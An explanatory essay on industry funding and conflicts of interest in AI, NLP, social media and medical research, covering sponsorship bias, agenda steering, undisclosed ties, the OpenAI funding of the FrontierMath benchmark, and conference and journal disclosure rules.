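Career records and counts of AI papers miss most of the fees, shares and favours that researchers receive from companies. Research on conflicts of interest looks for these ties and tests whether they matter. Much of it comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for studies of their own products. There is strong evidence that sponsored studies tend to produce the results sponsors want, but weaker evidence that sponsors get researchers to study the questions they prefer.

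### How common company ties are

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65 percent of 58,687 papers on natural language processing had at least one author who gave a company as their affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 percent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It averaged 35 percent at EMNLP, a leading conference, compared with 18 percent at workshops. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an author from a university or another non-commercial body.

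Bosten and Kleinberg treat all of these papers as having a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the work. That label fits when a Google engineer compares Google's translation system with a rival's, but less well when she publishes a dictionary of a minority language, since it is hard to say what findings would favor Google. Like other counts based on employers, theirs also misses shares and consulting fees. The 27.65 percent is therefore a good measure of how often companies take part in this research, but only a rough measure of how often money could bias it.

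"The Grey Hoodie Project" (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of faculty at four leading North American universities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), reports that a large majority of the computer scientists in the study had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one. By this measure, a single grant many years ago would count as much as a current salary. Craig Callender, a philosopher of science who wants stricter disclosure, calls the data dated and "super small" in the discussion below O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026).

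The Abdallas compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, asking readers to imagine a health policy conference at which tobacco companies had paid for many of the speakers and much of the event. In their view, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was in a similar position in 2019. Such sponsorship was common. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* reports on the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. Six of the ten organisations that supported the most conferences were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind. The top sponsors often gave more than $50,000 and in return received benefits such as access to lists of attendees looking for jobs.

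Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected that the Princeton article gave no evidence of company control. In his comment on the article, he said the conferences he knew paid their core costs from registration fees and used company money for extras such as student travel, so they could continue without that money. He added that companies had hired so many professors that academics might be setting the companies' agenda. He argued that universities, companies and governments agree about most technical priorities, such as developing models that need less computing power, but he wanted universities to act as a counterweight to industry in research on how AI affects society.

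Dietterich's distinction also helps show where the tobacco comparison applies. Cigarette makers could lose most of their business if scientists established that smoking caused cancer. A company that sells an AI method has less reason to want a wrong answer, because it usually wants to know whether the method works. The comparison is closer for studies of whether a product harms its users, which are a small part of AI research.

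### Whether sponsors get the results they want

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies of a drug were favourable, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, so some authors may have described their findings too generously. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show a difference.

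Poor methods do not seem to be the reason. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Companies might instead be paying for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. In 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, its antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac. With other funding, Effexor did better in only one trial out of three. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker paid for the trial.

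Most of this difference arose because some trials were never published. A trial was more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and the sponsor's advantage shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them. Other reforms began around the same time, but registration should reduce the advantage because it leaves a public record of trials whose results are never published.

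AI companies have a similar opportunity when they compare their models with rivals', since they can run many tests and publish only the ones they win. Meta's private trials before it released Llama 4 show how easy this is. But outsiders can often repeat a test of a public model for a few dollars, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method by collecting comparisons of the same two models on the same benchmark and checking whether the winner depends on who ran the test.

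### Whether sponsors get the questions they want

A sponsor can also benefit from accurate research if it is about a convenient subject. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and showed that companies favoured work on marketable products and activities. Seven used internal company documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

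*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* gives an example from nutrition, in which 40 percent of a set of projects sponsored by food companies looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm people, so the studies could all be sound. But a government that relied on them might fund sports fields and do nothing about processed food.

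The internal documents are the best evidence that some companies set out to change a field. The comparisons of topics are weaker evidence, because a food company may have looked for scientists who already studied exercise. Such a choice would still matter to the field, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues explain in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). They describe industrial selection, in which a company finds honest researchers whose questions or methods happen to suit it, funds them and otherwise leaves them alone.

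Suppose 100 researchers study political division on social media. Half study what users do, and half study how the platform's software ranks posts. Each publishes two papers a year. A company then gives grants to half of those who study users, and the extra staff let them publish four. The researchers now produce 150 papers a year on users and 100 on ranking, so the share on users has risen from 50 to 60 percent. If universities hire the next 100 researchers in proportion to these papers, and the company again funds half of those who study users, about 69 percent of the new group's papers will be on users.

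Nobody in the example has changed topic or distorted a result, so a study that followed each person's career, as many of the studies of patenting and company formation did, would find no change of direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report a similar case in heart medicine. Drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and this support helped those scientists become prominent.

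The article argues that technology companies have likewise encouraged research that blames users rather than product design for misinformation and polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false stories. The article illustrates its argument with selected cases, so it can't show how much the companies changed the field.

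Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, later looked for such a pattern in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They sorted the papers into five groups by the works each cited. Company ties were unusually common in the group on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in the group on how platforms behave. In the other three groups, on mental health, social networks and political behaviour, such ties were about as common as in the full sample.

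This only partly fits the worry about blaming users, because company ties were neither unusually common nor unusually rare in mental health research, which could badly damage a platform. Industrial selection could also have produced this pattern without any researcher changing topic.

A company can also steer research without paying anyone. Social media platforms have given outside researchers some data on what users post but very little on how their software selects what users see, so these researchers have mostly studied users. In one project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users but did not let them request the content those teenagers saw. The laboratories can study time spent on the platform, but not whether particular posts are harmful. DuPont's licence had a similar effect on research with its mice.

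Games companies can also influence research by choosing which data to share. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Niklas Johannes, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski used playing times supplied by Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America instead of players' memories. People who played more reported slightly higher well-being. The records made the measurement much better, but the study depended on the two companies' willingness to share them. A company might be less willing to help with a study of which players spend the most on loot boxes, the random rewards that some games sell. If so, researchers would know more about playing time than about spending, even if no company paid for a study.

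### Ties that papers leave out

The study of social media papers also compared the ties stated in each paper with those in public records. It counted a tie if, within the journal's reporting period of three to five years, any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or written a paper with their employees.

| Papers on social media in leading journals | Share |
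|---|---|
| With a company employee among the authors | 8 percent |
| With a declared competing interest | 13 percent |
| With any tie that a reader could find in the paper | 20 percent |
| With a tie in the paper or in public records | 49 percent |

Of the 227 papers whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie of this kind. Most of the ties the study found were past collaborations. A professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher may not consider this a competing interest, and some readers would agree. A paper counts even if only one author has a tie, and the study found ties for just 21 percent of the 1,210 authors.

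In other respects, the figures are probably too low, because the study could not detect shareholdings, unconditional gifts or most consulting. The team checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public records had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

Company ties were concentrated among the most prominent researchers. One-tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more of these papers had a tie. Prominent researchers often become editors and reviewers. Editors with ties handled 35 percent of the papers that had an academic editor, and about 30 percent of the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named had ties. If these editors and reviewers prefer the kind of question they study, they can influence what independent researchers publish and therefore choose to study.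 The study did not test whether this happens. It also did not determine whether company support made researchers prominent or companies sought out researchers who already were.

Disclosure can matter even more when researchers advise on policy. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that require heavy commitment. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't mention. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. Casper and colleagues think a policymaker who knew about these ties might have read the article differently, because AI companies could gain from a delay in regulation.

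In October 2024 the article's authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that they were giving their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so Casper and colleagues still regard the ties as undisclosed. Most of these ties were not secret within AI, but a legislator could easily have been unaware of them. Facebook, for example, publicised Joelle Pineau's two posts in 2018. The omission does not show that the argument was wrong or that the five wrote it to help their companies, and the other 12 authors supported the same position.

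### The funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Around the same time, the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper added thanks to OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company.

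The January 2025 post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, brought OpenAI's funding of the benchmark to wider attention. According to the post, many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and answers, except the answers to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It could have told the contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but told only some of them.

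Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the comments below the post and said that the institute should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Critics replied that the company could still benefit by using the answers to test dozens of small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that o3's result was genuine but could not vouch for it until the institute had run its own test.

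The secrecy also affected the mathematicians' choice of work. Some people in the discussion thought that contributors had wanted to help the world notice dangerous advances in AI and would have refused to help a company speed them up. Others might have been glad to work for OpenAI. Neither group could choose without knowing about the sponsor. Researchers need this information when they decide whether to join a project, but discussions of disclosure usually concern readers.

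Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about sponsors and access to data before they took part. Its *Our Funding* now lists its larger donations and contracts, including further work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026. It also discloses that the institute invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Most of the institute's money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

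### Disclosure rules

AI conferences have different disclosure rules. Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in 2025 that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, did not require authors to state conflicts of interest. They proposed adding a short statement or a checkbox at submission. This would be most useful for disclosing shares, consulting and past grants, since papers already list company affiliations.

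NeurIPS has had a stronger rule since 2020, requiring authors to declare both the funding for a paper and related financial interests outside it. They do this only in the final version, because a declaration could reveal their identities to reviewers, who are not supposed to know them. Readers can therefore take the declaration into account, but it cannot inform the decision to accept the paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations has only suggested that authors mention conflicts and sponsorship in an optional ethics statement.

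In July 2026 Callender and Cailin O'Connor, another philosopher of science, asked philosophy journals to adopt a much broader rule. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) reproduces much of their letter. They want authors to disclose jobs, consulting, grants and investments that could reasonably appear related to their research, as well as unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. Under this rule, researchers who depended on a platform's data would have to say so even if they received no money.

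O'Connor and Callender wrote that technology companies were sponsoring much research on AI ethics, and that a company could skew a field by supporting only convenient lines of inquiry. By the time their article appeared, about 170 people had signed a proposal that journals require conflict-of-interest declarations. *The Journal of Philosophy* said it would consider the proposal, and *Philosophy of Science* already requires a declaration, according to its *Publishing ethics*.

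Patrick Lin, a philosopher, signed the letter but doubted that he could find out who had sponsored every conference trip he had taken in 20 years. Callender replied that drug companies had once won over doctors with trips to places like the Bahamas, and that each field would have to keep working out where to draw the line.

Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, accepts disclosure of industry funding but disputes the reason for it. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, he argues that most work on AI ethics is already critical of AI because journals and funders reward finding problems with it, so a few researchers with industry money make the field less one-sided. He thinks the Mellon Foundation, which dominates private funding of the humanities and has put social justice first since 2020, has more influence on what philosophers study. Callender answered that a few industry-funded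 scientists were enough to delay action on tobacco and climate change.

Kumar is right that companies are not the only funders who can change research questions. Researchers' careers and convictions also affect these questions. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* gives a reason to treat company money separately: a sponsor can amplify one set of interests across many researchers, whereas individuals bring different interests. But a large foundation can do this too, so the argument supports disclosing all major funding, not just industry funding.

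### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of hypothetical drug trials and randomly varied the stated funding source. The doctors trusted a trial less if a company had paid for it, whether the trial was well or poorly designed. Oostrom's results suggest that some discount is justified, but a reader who applies it to every company-funded study will underrate the good ones.

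Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had some people advise others on the value of jars of coins. Advisers who earned more when the others guessed too high gave inflated advice, and inflated it further when they had to reveal how they were paid. Their listeners discounted the advice, but not enough. The advisers may have felt that having warned their listeners entitled them to exaggerate. A scientist has more to lose from exaggerating than someone in a brief experiment, since colleagues may check her work for years.

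Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to see or not see authors' conflict of interest statements, and collected about 3,000 reviews of real papers. The statements had no clear effect on the reviewers' ratings. AI conferences that gave reviewers the same information might give up some anonymity for little benefit.

These experiments examine how people judge a claim or give advice. They do not show whether disclosure changes which problems researchers choose, and there is less reason to expect that it would. A declaration lets readers treat a sponsored result with caution, but they cannot tell from it which other studies the researchers might have done. Disclosure may be more useful to funders. If declarations showed that company money was concentrated in research on users, a public agency could pay independent researchers to study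 the platforms.
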